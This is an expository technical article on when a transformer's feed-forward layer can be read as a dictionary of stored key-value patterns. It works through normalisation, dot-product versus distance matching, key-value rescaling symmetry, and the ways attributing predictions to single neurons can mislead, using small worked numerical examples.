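# When a transformer's feed-forward layer can be read as a dictionary of prototypes, and when credit given to single neurons misleads

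## What a feed-forward layer computes and what is claimed about it

A transformer is the neural network design behind most current language models. It takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, produces a probability for each token that could come next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design, which alternates attention layers, which carry information between positions, with feed-forward layers, or MLP layers, which process each position separately. Feed-forward layers hold two thirds of a typical model's weights, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020).

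Many researchers describe a feed-forward layer as a dictionary in which each unit stores a pattern, responds when the input resembles it, and adds a stored vector to the model's running state. On this view, one can credit a prediction to particular units. One part of the description is algebra and holds for any feed-forward layer, even one with random weights. The other parts are empirical claims or conventions, and each can fail while the rest hold.

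### The running state and its scale

At each position the model keeps a vector of $d$ numbers called the residual stream. The Bau Lab's class notes credit this idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector, and every layer computes an update and adds it to the stream. The final stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify this additive structure as the property that lets researchers split a prediction by component.

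In most current models, a normalisation step rescales the stream to a fixed size before it enters each layer, whereas the 2017 design normalised after each addition. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries; LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries first. Both give a vector of squared length $d$ (setting aside learned scaling factors, one per coordinate), so doubling the stream vector leaves the layer's input unchanged. Zhang and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations and remark that high-level interpretability studies often do the same. Omitting it is harmless when describing what one layer adds, but much less so when working out what would happen if the layer had added something else.

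After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one column per vocabulary token. The dot product of the normalised stream with a token's column is that token's score, or logit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by their sum.

### The layer as a sum of stored vectors

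Write $x$ for the normalised stream, as a row vector. Leaving out constant terms, the plain feed-forward layer is

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V .$$

$K$ and $V$ are learned matrices with one row per hidden coordinate. Vaswani and colleagues used 2,048 hidden coordinates with $d = 512$. A hidden coordinate together with its weights is a neuron. Row $i$ of $K$ is the neuron's key $k_i$, and row $i$ of $V$ is its value $v_i$. The dot product $x \cdot k_i$ is the pre-activation, and applying $f$ to it gives the activation $a_i$. In the original design $f$ was ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many later models use GELU, a similar but smooth function that dips slightly below zero.

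Multiplying a row of numbers by a matrix means adding up the matrix's rows, each weighted by the corresponding number. So

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i , \qquad a_i = f(x \cdot k_i).$$

In models with biases, a bias inside $f$ shifts the point at which a neuron starts to respond, and a bias outside $f$ adds a constant vector that does not come from any neuron.

The identity holds whether or not the model has been trained. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance in feed-forward outputs several decompositions recover. In a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, a sparse autoencoder (a separately trained model that represents activations using a few features from a large set) recovered about 70%. The layer's own keys and values recovered 100%, as the identity guarantees, and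 so did those of a randomly initialised model.

The identity also doesn't fix the size of an activation. With ReLU, doubling a key and halving its value doubles the activation but leaves the layer's output unchanged for every input. Ye and colleagues allow for this in one of their variants by multiplying each activation by the length of its value. A layer with no $f$ would leave far more freedom in choosing keys and values. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) note in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* that a purely linear layer has no unique expression as keys and values.

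Newer models mostly replace the plain layer with a gated one. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several versions, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with the version known as SwiGLU. A gated neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector $g_i$ and a linear input vector $u_i$, and multiplies the two responses:

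$$a_i = \mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot u_i), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Shazeer found that the gated versions predicted text better at equal size and offered no explanation beyond "divine benevolence". The output of a gated layer is still a weighted sum, because that form doesn't depend on how $a_i$ is computed. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) covers both gated and ungated layers by replacing $f(x \cdot k_i)$ with an arbitrary function of the input.

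The word "key" is harder to apply to a gated neuron, because there is no agreement on which vector is "the stored pattern". *STEM* (2026) calls $u_i$ the key and treats the gate vectors as a second set of keys. Ye and colleagues use the term for $g_i$, the vector inside the Swish. Without the Swish, the two vectors would be interchangeable and the choice wouldn't matter. Breslow (2026) shows in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* that applying the non-linearity to one of them breaks this symmetry.

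### Three neurons by hand

In this example, the stream has two numbers, the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and the unembedding has columns $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. A's logit is therefore the first coordinate of the normalised stream, and B's is the second. The model uses RMSNorm and ReLU, and this is its last layer. The stream reaches the layer as $(3,3)$. Its root mean square is 3, so the layer's input is $x = (1,1)$.

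| Neuron | Key | Pre-activation | Activation | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | (4, −2) | (8, −4) |
| 2 | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | (1, 1) | (3, 3) |
| 3 | (−2, 1) | −1 | 0 | (0, 5) | (0, 0) |

The layer's output is the sum of the last column, $(11,-1)$. Adding it to the stream gives $(14,2)$, with root mean square 10, and the final normalisation turns that into $(1.4,\,0.2)$. These are the logits of A and B, and the softmax gives A a probability of 0.77. (With GELU, neuron 3 would have an activation of about −0.16 and would subtract a little of its value.)

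### A memory without competition

The vocabulary of keys and values comes from memory networks. In the model of Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, each memory slot held an actual item, such as one sentence of a short story about who carried the apple where. The network took the inner product of a question with every slot, passed the results through a softmax, and returned the average of the slots' output vectors under those weights. With a fixed set of learned keys and values in place of the sentences, this becomes

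$$\mathrm{MN}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(xK^\top)\,V .$$

Geva and colleagues compare the feed-forward layer to a softmax memory, whose formula differs only in the function applied between the keys and the values. That function makes each neuron's weight depend on the other neurons' pre-activations. Feeding the pre-activations 2, 3 and −1 from the example into a softmax gives weights of 0.27, 0.72 and 0.01, and an output of roughly $(1.78,\,0.26)$. Doubling neuron 2's key lowers neuron 1's weight from 0.27 to 0.02, although neither neuron 1's key nor the input has changed. In the feed-forward layer, neuron 1's activation stays at 2.

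So each key in a feed-forward layer affects only its own neuron's activation. That activation does not show whether the key matched the input better than the other keys did, and the activations need not sum to one. If no key gives a positive pre-activation, a ReLU layer without biases adds nothing, whereas the weights in a softmax memory always sum to one, however poor the best match. A softmax memory also returns a weighted average of its values, so its output can never be longer than the longest value. The feed-forward output in the example, $(11,-1)$, is more than twice as long as any of the three values.

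Vaswani and colleagues had already described the feed-forward layer as a kind of attention over parameters in an appendix to an early version of their paper. They tried replacing it with softmax attention over learned keys and values. Two such models, the same size as the original, scored 25.5 and 25.9 on a standard measure of English–German translation quality, against 25.8 for the original. In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) merged the learned keys and values into the attention layer with no loss of performance. Keeping the feed-forward layer separate and replacing ReLU with softmax worked less well.

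These experiments show that a softmax memory can replace a feed-forward layer in a model trained with it from the start. They don't show what an ordinary layer does. Geva and colleagues raised this objection to the 2019 result and studied the layer's contents rather than its form. They conjectured that each key captures a pattern in the text and that the matching value represents the tokens likely to follow. They supported this with a study in which people looked for patterns in the texts that activated each key most strongly.

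This reading now has many uses. Oh and colleagues describe methods that edit facts in a trained model by treating the value matrix as an associative memory. *STEM* uses the reading to decide which of the gated layer's matrices an embedding table can replace. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) uses a related form of associative memory to construct layers that store a given set of facts. Zhang and colleagues survey work that locates components such as neurons and then adjusts them, for purposes ranging from safety and bias to multilingual ability. An engineer who changes a neuron for such a purpose relies on a claim about what that neuron does, as well as on the fact that the layer computes a weighted sum.

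### Five statements

The dictionary description bundles together at least five statements:

- (a) The layer's output is a weighted sum of stored vectors.
- (b) Each activation measures how closely the input matches a stored pattern.
- (c) The value can be read as what the neuron adds to the prediction.
- (d) The output can be divided into shares, one per neuron.
- (e) A neuron's share equals what would change without it.

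Only (a) is an identity, but papers often move from it to the next claim without noting the difference. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), for instance, writes out the weighted sum, then describes the key as setting the activation by "measuring how well the input matches its learned pattern". The equation contains a dot product, which grows with the key's length as well as its alignment with the input. In the example, neuron 1's key is identical to the input and neuron 2's key points 45 degrees away from it, yet neuron 2 has the larger activation.

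The word "pattern" also has two meanings in that sentence. The key is a direction in the residual stream, while the patterns people report are in text, such as sentences that end in a certain word. The earlier layers turn the text into the vectors that reach the keys, and those vectors shift with context. *MemoryLLM* (2026) lists this as one limitation of the key-value reading and proposes a different architecture partly to avoid it.

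To read a value as a contribution to the prediction, we multiply it by the unembedding. For each unit of activation, neuron 1's value then raises A's logit by 4 and lowers B's by 2. This works in the example because no layer follows. Geva and colleagues did the same for every layer of a 16-layer model, but they called it naive to assume that all layers share one embedding space. Oh and colleagues find that most neurons in a model they trained act through later layers and that few show up in the logits. Even in the last layer, a value can change the logits without changing the prediction. Neuron 2's value adds equally to A and B, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so by this reading neuron 2 contributes nothing to the prediction.

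The layer's output vector is a weighted sum, so each neuron's share of it is its term in that sum. Dividing a prediction into shares also requires choosing which number to divide and what to hold fixed. The usual choice, direct attribution, divides a logit and holds the final normalisation at its actual scale, here 10. A's logit of 1.4 then splits exactly into 0.3 from the incoming stream, 0.8 from neuron 1, 0.3 from neuron 2 and nothing from neuron 3. If we instead divide the gap of 1.2 between the logits of A and B, neuron 1 receives all of it. Both divisions add up correctly, and the algebra does not favour either, but neuron 2 gets a share of 0.3 in the first and nothing in the second.

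Ablation tests (e) by setting a neuron's activation to zero and running the rest of the model again. Without neuron 1, the final stream is $(6,6)$, which normalises to $(1,1)$. A's logit falls from 1.4 to 1.0, a drop of 0.4, which is half of the neuron's share. Without neuron 2, the stream is $(11,-1)$, with root mean square 7.81, and A's logit rises slightly to 1.41, even though neuron 2's share of that logit under direct attribution was 0.3. The equality also fails for the gap between the tokens' logits. Neuron 2's share of the gap is zero, but removing it widens the gap from 1.2 to 1.54 and raises A's probability from 0.77 to 0.82. This happens because neuron 2 lengthened the stream, so the final normalisation shrank every other contribution. In a full model, the layers in between would also respond to the removal.

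## Algebra: when the strongest response marks the closest stored pattern

According to statement (b), each activation measures how closely the input matches a stored pattern. But a neuron computes a dot product, and closeness usually means a small distance or angle. These three measures rank keys in the same order only under certain conditions, which follow from a few lines of algebra.

### Distance and dot product

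The squared distance between an input $x$ and a key $k$ is

$$\|x-k\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|k\|^2 - 2\,x\cdot k .$$

Take one input and many keys. The term $\|x\|^2$ is the same for every key, so it doesn't affect which key is nearest. Rearranging the rest gives

$$x\cdot k_i-\tfrac12\|k_i\|^2=\tfrac12\left(\|x\|^2-\|x-k_i\|^2\right).$$

The right side is largest for the nearest key, and the left side is a pre-activation with a bias of $-\tfrac12\|k_i\|^2$. So if every neuron has that bias, the largest pre-activation always marks the nearest key. Adding the same constant to every bias doesn't change the ranking, so the biases can be dropped when all keys have the same length. With any other biases, a farther key gets a stronger response than a nearer one for some inputs.

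For example, let $x=(0.6,\,0.8)$, which has length 1, and take two keys:

| Key | Length | Distance from $x$ | Dot product | Bias $-\tfrac12\lVert k\rVert^2$ | Dot product plus bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1=(0.6,\,0.8)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| $k_2=(3,\,0)$ | 3 | 2.53 | 1.8 | −4.5 | −2.7 |

As in the earlier three-neuron example, a longer key gives a stronger response than a key identical to the input, here 1.8 compared with 1. Adding the biases reverses the order, and after a ReLU only the first neuron is active.

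Many search systems look for the stored vector with the largest dot product, so engineers who build them know this problem well. *Maximum Inner-Product Search using Tree Data-structures* (2012) notes that this search is equivalent to finding the nearest vector if all the stored vectors have the same length. For unequal lengths, Bruch (2024), in *Foundations of Vector Retrieval*, turns nearest-vector search into dot-product search by appending $-\tfrac12$ to the query and $\|k\|^2$ to each stored vector, which is the bias above in another form. *Fast and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search for High-Dimensional LLM Embeddings* (2026) turns dot-product search into nearest-vector search. It appends $\sqrt{M^2-\|k\|^2}$ to each stored vector and 0 to the query, where $M$ is at least the greatest stored length. All the extended vectors then have length $M$, so the one with the largest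 dot product is the nearest. With $M=3$, $k_1$ becomes $(0.6,\,0.8,\,2.83)$ and lies 2.83 from the query, while $k_2$ gets a zero and stays 2.53 away. The strongest response therefore marks the nearest extended vector, but the extra coordinate moves short keys away from every input.

Closeness in angle is a third criterion, distinct from distance and dot product. Of the keys $(0.12,\,0.16)$, $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and $(3,\,0)$, the first points in the same direction as $x$, the second is nearest to $x$, and the third has the largest dot product with $x$. When the keys have equal length, all three criteria pick the same key.

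Under the dot product, a stored vector may not be the best match for itself, since a longer vector in the same direction scores higher. Bruch proves that this becomes unlikely in high dimensions if every coordinate of every stored vector is an independent draw from one distribution with mean zero. A vector's dot product with itself then grows in proportion to the dimension $d$, while its dot product with an unrelated vector averages zero and has a spread that grows only with $\sqrt d$. In simulations with 100,000 random vectors, the result held even for distributions with a non-zero mean. It held for some real collections and clearly failed for others.

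This theorem gives the dictionary reading only limited support. Its assumption of independent coordinates already makes all the vectors nearly equal in length, and it covers only inputs that equal a stored vector. For partial matches, small differences in length matter more. If the best-aligned key has a cosine of 0.30 with the input and another key has 0.25, the second has the larger dot product if it is more than 20% longer than the first. *Understanding and Improving Proximity Graph based Maximum Inner Product Search* (2019) describes this general tendency as "norm bias", meaning that long vectors are much more likely to have the largest inner product.

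### What normalisation supplies

Normalisation fixes a length, so it looks like a candidate for the missing condition. LayerNorm works in four steps:

1. It subtracts the mean, which geometrically removes the vector's component along the all-ones vector $(1,1,\dots,1)$.
2. It rescales the result to length $\sqrt d$.
3. It multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, $\gamma$.
4. It adds a learned bias, $\beta$.

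RMSNorm skips the first step and usually the last. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) described the first two steps in this geometric form in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*. The length after step 2 is very slightly below $\sqrt d$ because implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Step 3 partly undoes this. The gain stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, so the length of the vector that reaches the keys depends on its direction (*Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, 2024). In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024), Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured vectors before and after each normalisation. In Llama 3 8B, where $\sqrt d$ is 64, the vectors entering the feed-forward layers had an average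 length of 21.3 and a maximum of 39.7.

The remedy is to move the gain and bias into the neuron. Write $z$ for the vector after step 2, $\gamma\odot z$ for coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and $b$ for the neuron's own bias. Then

$$(\gamma\odot z+\beta)\cdot k+b \;=\; z\cdot(\gamma\odot k)+(\beta\cdot k+b).$$

The neuron with key $\gamma\odot k$ and bias $\beta\cdot k+b$ responds to $z$ exactly as the original neuron responds to the full LayerNorm output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the same step for a whole weight matrix. After this folding, every input again has length $\sqrt d$, apart from the effect of the small constant. From here on, $x$ means the vector after step 2, and keys and biases are the folded ones.

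Folding the gain into the keys changes their lengths but doesn't tend to equalise them. A gain of $(0.5,\,2)$ would turn $k_1$ and $k_2$ from the table, with lengths 1 and 3, into $(0.3,\,1.6)$ and $(1.5,\,0)$, with lengths 1.63 and 1.5. A different gain could just as easily make the lengths less equal. Comparisons of key lengths should therefore use the folded keys, although this may matter little in some models. *Observable Propagation* (2023) reports nearly constant gains within each normalisation layer of the model it examined, and a constant gain multiplies all keys by the same number. The evidence is rather indirect, because the paper compares the variance of the gains with the size of the embedding entries, not the size of the gains.

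In a LayerNorm model, the folded key's component along the all-ones vector also has no effect. After step 1 the entries of $x$ sum to zero, so $x\cdot(1,1,\dots,1)=0$, and adding any multiple of the all-ones vector to the key leaves every response unchanged. In three dimensions, for example, the keys $(0.5,\,-0.5,\,0)$ and $(5,\,4,\,4.5)$ differ by 4.5 in every entry, so they give the same response to every input, although their lengths are 0.71 and 7.83. The measured length of a key, or its angle with the input, therefore means little until one removes this component.

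With RMSNorm, the component along the all-ones vector does matter, but perhaps not much. Gupta and colleagues found that before normalisation, stream vectors were on average within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle to the all-ones vector in six of the seven models, including both that use RMSNorm. The exception was GPT-2 XL, at 101 degrees. A LayerNorm model can also be converted exactly into an RMSNorm model. *GLF-Q* (2026), which deals with vision transformers, does this by moving the mean subtraction into the weights that write to the stream, so that only RMSNorm remains.

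So what does the fixed input length buy? With $\theta$ for the angle between input and key,

$$x\cdot k=\sqrt d\,\|k\|\cos\theta .$$

For any one neuron, $\sqrt d\,\|k\|$ is a constant. Its pre-activation depends on the angle alone, and the inputs that give it the highest pre-activations are the ones closest to its key, in distance as well as in angle. Without normalisation, a long input that matched poorly could beat a short one that matched exactly. This supports the method of Geva and colleagues, who looked at the texts that activated each key most strongly. (A gated neuron multiplies two such responses, so no single angle determines its activation.)

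Normalizing the input's length does not help when comparing different neurons on the same input, because the length of the query does not affect which stored vector gives the largest dot product (*Asymmetric LSH (ALSH) for Sublinear Time Maximum Inner Product Search (MIPS)*, 2014). The lengths of the keys do matter, and neither LayerNorm nor RMSNorm changes them.

### How much trained keys differ in length

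Ordinary training may bring key lengths fairly close to equal for reasons unrelated to pattern matching. In *Learnable Multipliers*, Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026) argue that two forces set the size of weights in standard training. Random noise in the updates makes weights grow, and weight decay, a steady pull towards zero, shrinks them. Their size therefore depends more on the learning rate and decay strength than on the data. The researchers also found that the lengths of gate vectors varied very little within each layer.

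They then gave each row and column of the weight matrices a learnable multiplier, which let the lengths adapt. The spread of gate-vector lengths widened considerably, and the average score of a model with about half a billion parameters on seven benchmarks rose from 30.8% to 32.0%. The multipliers acted on other parts of the model too, so the gain doesn't belong to the gate vectors alone. Still, it suggests that near-equal keys are a by-product of the training recipe that a better recipe might remove. (Some architectures impose equal lengths by design.)

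Ding (2026), in *A Mesoscopic View of Transformer Weights Through Row and Column Scale Fields*, measured gate-vector lengths in a model with 70 million parameters. In one set of runs that stopped after 5,000 steps, the standard deviation of the logarithm of length was typically 0.19, so an ordinary gate vector was about 20% longer or shorter than the median. In longer runs, the spread peaked early and had fallen to 0.07 by step 30,000. Ding used the raw rows, without folding in the gains.

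A 7% spread in length can change which key gives the strongest response, because each of these layers has 1,376 neurons and the best-aligned key is likely to have close competitors. If the best-aligned key has a cosine of 0.30 with the input, another key with a cosine of 0.29 gives a stronger response when it is 4% longer. A few unusually long keys could also give the strongest response often without affecting the standard deviation much. Ding found that the tails of these distributions, and even the direction of their skew, changed with the training data.

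In the same runs, the gate weights started at a typical size of 0.02 and grew by a factor of about 2.8, so a gate vector with 512 entries ended up about 1.3 long. The normalised input, before the gain, is 22.6 long. For a key of this length, the correction $\tfrac12\|k\|^2$ is only about 0.8, while a perfectly aligned input would produce a response of 29. Dot product and distance therefore rank these keys almost identically, but only because every key is far from every input. Angle is a more useful measure of closeness here, and it gives the same ranking as dot product only to the extent that the keys are equally long.

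### Half-spheres and caps

After normalisation, all inputs lie on a sphere. A ReLU neuron without a bias is active wherever $x\cdot k>0$, which is the half of the sphere less than 90 degrees from its key $k$. Activation alone is therefore weak evidence that the input matches the key, since it only rules out inputs in the other half.

A negative bias $b$ raises the bar. The neuron is now active only if

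$$\cos\theta>\frac{-b}{\sqrt d\,\|k\|},$$

and the half-sphere shrinks to a cap centred on the key's direction. If $-b$ reaches $\sqrt d\,\|k\|$, the cap vanishes and the neuron is never active. In the two-dimensional example, where inputs have length 1, a bias of −0.5 restricts the first neuron to inputs within 60 degrees of its key, or a third of the circle. The second neuron's bias of −4.5 silences it altogether, because no input of length 1 gives it a dot product above 3. More generally, a neuron with bias $-\tfrac12\|k\|^2$ is active exactly where the input is nearer to its key than to the origin, and every input of length 1 is nearer to the origin than to $(3,\,0)$.

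In high dimensions, a neuron can be highly selective without requiring a close match to its key, because even a wide cap can contain few inputs. If inputs were spread evenly over the sphere, their cosines with a given key would follow roughly a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.031 in 1,024 dimensions. A neuron that requires a cosine of at least 0.1 would be active for about 0.07% of inputs, although its cap extends 84 degrees from its centre. Real inputs are not spread evenly, so these figures are only a guide.

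Trained models contain some neurons of this kind. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared GPT-2 models trained from five different random starting points and looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in each. Across 100 million tokens, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized model passed their threshold. These neurons tended to have large weights and large negative biases. Their pre-activations were usually negative and occasionally very high, the pattern a small cap would produce. The other neurons usually had pre-activations close to a normal distribution, much as a random direction might produce.

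Large weights with a large negative bias resemble the condition $b=-\tfrac12\|k\|^2$, but Gurnee and colleagues did not test that relation, and their measure of weight size combines the input and output weights.

The models that Ding trained have no biases to shrink the half-sphere. A part of the residual stream that stays nearly the same at every position could shrink it instead, since its dot product with each key is nearly constant.

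### A pattern among other components

In a transformer, the input vector compared with a key is itself a sum. The last feed-forward layer of a 32-layer model receives the rescaled sum of 64 vectors: the embedding, 32 attention outputs and 31 feed-forward outputs. One of these vectors may match the key perfectly even though the sum does not.

Suppose the stream is $(3,\,0)$ and the key is $(1,\,0)$. RMSNorm turns the stream into $(1.41,\,0)$, so its cosine with the key is 1 and the response is 1.41. If another component then adds $(0,\,3)$, which is at a right angle to the key, the stream becomes $(3,\,3)$ and normalises to $(1,\,1)$. The cosine drops to 0.71 and the response drops to 1, although the original pattern is unchanged. Without normalisation, the dot product would be 3 in both cases. With it, a neuron with a bias of −1.2 would be active for the first input and inactive for the second.

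With $m$ unrelated components of the same size, the cosine falls to $1/\sqrt{1+m}$, so three of them reduce it to 0.5. If the 64 vectors in the 32-layer model were equally long and mutually orthogonal, each would have a cosine of 0.125 with their sum, an angle of 83 degrees. Real contributions are neither equally long nor orthogonal, and a component that overlaps with the key also raises or lowers the response directly.

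A cosine of 0.125 can still be strong enough to detect. In 4,096 dimensions it is eight standard deviations above the average for a random direction, so a neuron with a suitable bias could pick out that one component quite reliably. The neuron would then be detecting a feature that many different inputs can share. The input as a whole would still be almost at a right angle to the key, so "prototype" is a poor description of what the key stores.

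### Activations have no common unit

All of this takes the lengths of keys as given, but in a ReLU layer they are partly arbitrary, because the value can offset a change in the key's length. With biases included, the exchange works for any positive number $c$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x\cdot ck+cb)\,\frac{v}{c}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x\cdot k+b)\,v .$$

With the two keys from the first example and no biases, the second neuron's activation was 1.8 and the first's was 1. Rescaling the second neuron with $c=\tfrac13$ changes its key to $(1,\,0)$, triples the length of its value, and lowers its activation to 0.6. The first neuron now has the larger activation, although the layer still computes the same function.

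One can therefore rewrite any ReLU layer without biases so that all its keys have length 1, after which the strongest response marks the nearest key. If the biases are all negative, choosing $c=-2b/\|k\|^2$ for each neuron gives it the bias that the nearest-key condition requires. For example, the key $(3,\,0)$ with a bias of −1.5 has $c=\tfrac13$ and becomes the key $(1,\,0)$ with a bias of −0.5. Which neuron responds most strongly thus depends on how the model happens to divide each neuron's scale between key and value, and can't be determined from the layer's function alone.

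The rescaling does not change the contribution $a_iv_i$, its length $a_i\|v_i\|$, the product $\|k_i\|\,\|v_i\|$, or the angle at which a neuron becomes active. But $a_i\|v_i\|$ measures how much a neuron adds to the residual stream, and the neuron that adds the most is not necessarily the one whose key best matches the input.

The symmetry is not exact for GELU, because multiplying its input by $c$ doesn't multiply its output by $c$. In a SwiGLU layer it is exact for the linear input vector $u_i$ and the value $v_i$, provided the gate vector stays as it is. (There $c$ can even be negative, which matters for the meaning of signs.)

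Ding tested this on a trained model by editing the weights in all six layers. Evening out the ratios of $\|u_i\|$ to $\|v_i\|$ across neurons, while keeping each product fixed, changed the loss by about one part in ten million, which is rounding error. Evening out the products instead, while keeping the overall size of each matrix fixed, raised the loss by 0.010 and 0.016 nats per token on two text samples. This second effect is small and comes from a single model, but it is at least 80,000 times the first.

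Training influences how length is divided between the two vectors. In Ding's runs, the lengths of $u_i$ and $v_i$ had a correlation of about 0.9 across neurons after 30,000 steps. Weight decay is a plausible cause, since for a given product the sum of the squared lengths is smallest when the two are equal. When Velikanov and colleagues trained without weight decay, the ratio between the multipliers for attention queries and keys drifted, while their product stayed stable. Raw activations in a standard model may therefore be roughly comparable as a result of the training recipe. They still understate the differences between neurons, because a neuron with a long $u_i$ tends to have a long $v_i$ as well.

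### Does LayerNorm give each direction a single meaning?

The LessWrong post *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* draws a stronger conclusion from the geometry of normalisation. It responds to earlier work on networks with ReLU-like activations. The neurons' thresholds divide the input space of such a network into regions, and within each region the network applies one fixed affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). A vector that grows longer without changing direction can cross from one region into another, so the same direction could have different effects at different lengths. That would make it hard to give the direction a single meaning.

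The post defines a set of vectors as monosemantic for a layer if the layer applies the same affine map to all of them. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm before every feed-forward layer, and LayerNorm sends $v$ and $2v$ to the same point, so the feed-forward layer applies the same affine map to all positive multiples of a vector. The post concludes that researchers can interpret directions without considering magnitude, and that models without LayerNorm might be harder to interpret.

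The post's central step is correct, apart from the small constant in the denominator. A reply gave a shorter proof, which checks directly that $v$ and a positive multiple of $v$ normalise to the same vector. The step matters less than the title suggests. In a ReLU layer without biases, the sign of $x\cdot k$ doesn't change when $x$ is scaled up, so each direction stays in one region with or without normalisation. LayerNorm makes a difference here only because GPT-2 has biases. GPT-2 also uses GELU, which makes the boundaries between regions gradual, as the post acknowledges.

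Another reply raised a more serious problem. The argument covers only a stream that consists of a single direction, and other components in the stream can push the normalised vector into a different region. The author agreed and wished the post had said so more clearly.

RMSNorm scales a stream of $(3,\,3)$ to $(1,\,1)$, which leaves the neuron with key $(1,\,0)$ and bias −1.2 inactive, at $1-1.2=-0.2$. Doubling only the first component gives $(6,\,3)$, which normalises to $(1.26,\,0.63)$, and the neuron becomes active, at about 0.06. So a component's magnitude matters whenever the stream contains anything else, as it always does in a trained transformer. LayerNorm behaves the same way in three or more dimensions. *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, another forum post, explains that this happens because normalisation bends straight lines and planes, and can even serve as a network's only non-linearity.

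The reply that raised the problem of other components also suggested that many of them might cancel out, like random noise. The author proposed testing this by rotating a normalised vector gradually towards a chosen direction and measuring how smoothly the layer's output changes. A smooth change would suggest that the boundaries between regions matter little in practice. Even so, the definition does not fully justify the word "monosemantic" in the title. The word usually means that a unit stands for one concept people can recognise, but a single affine map can serve any number of concepts.

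*Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports removing every LayerNorm layer from all the GPT-2 models by fine-tuning, which allows a direct comparison on the post's second conclusion. The removal raised the loss of GPT-2 XL by only 0.03. Contrary to the post, the paper argues that LayerNorm hinders interpretability by making individual components more interdependent. The two views are algebraically compatible, because LayerNorm makes the overall length of the stream irrelevant to the next layer but also makes the effect of each component depend on the size of all the others.

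## Small-network experiments: when units learn whole patterns and when they share features

The algebra treats the keys as given, so it does not show whether training produces keys that resemble whole inputs, such as a complete handwritten digit, or fragments that many inputs share. Krotov and Hopfield (*Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, 2016) obtained both kinds in one family of networks, mainly by changing the activation function.

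### From an associative memory to a hidden layer

An associative memory stores patterns and completes partial ones. In John Hopfield's classic 1982 version, each state of the network has an energy, the stored patterns are low points of this energy, and units switch on or off whenever that lowers it. Dehghani (2026) points out in *Memory as an Energy Landscape* that each connection in such a network sums contributions from all the patterns, so no pattern can be read from a single connection.

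Krotov and Hopfield changed the energy function. Suppose each memory has a part $k_i$ that covers the pixels of an image and a part $v_i$ that covers its ten possible labels. For an image $x$ and label units $c$, the energy is

$$E(x,c)=-\sum_i F(k_i\cdot x+v_i\cdot c),$$

where $F(z)=z^n$ for positive $z$ and zero otherwise. A power of $n=2$ is close to the classic model. Higher powers make the energy fall more steeply near each memory, so more memories fit before they interfere.

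To classify an image, hold the pixels fixed and start every label unit at a tiny negative value, $-\varepsilon$. Switching label $\alpha$ to $+\varepsilon$ lowers the energy by

$$\sum_i\left[F(k_i\cdot x+\varepsilon v_{i\alpha})-F(k_i\cdot x-\varepsilon v_{i\alpha})\right]\approx 2\varepsilon\sum_i F'(k_i\cdot x)\,v_{i\alpha},$$

leaving out the small effect of the other labels. Dividing by $2\varepsilon$ gives the score

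$$s_\alpha=\sum_i F'(k_i\cdot x)\,v_{i\alpha}.$$

This is the weighted sum of a plain feed-forward layer, with the derivative of the energy function as the activation function, $f=F'$. One update of the memory therefore does the same computation as a network with one hidden layer. With $n=2$ the activation is ReLU, up to a factor of 2, and with $n=30$ it is a rectified 29th power.

### Features at low powers, whole digits at high ones

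Raising the power increases the best-matching key's activation relative to the others. If two keys give pre-activations of 10 and 9, the second neuron's activation is 90% of the first's in a ReLU network, but less than 5% with a 29th power.

Krotov and Hopfield trained networks with 2,000 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, and compared $n=2$, 3, 20 and 30. At $n=2$ and 3, none of the keys they displayed looked like a digit. At $n=20$ many did, and at $n=30$ most were whole digits or large parts of one. Accuracy stayed competitive up to about $n=20$, so networks with either kind of key can classify digits well.

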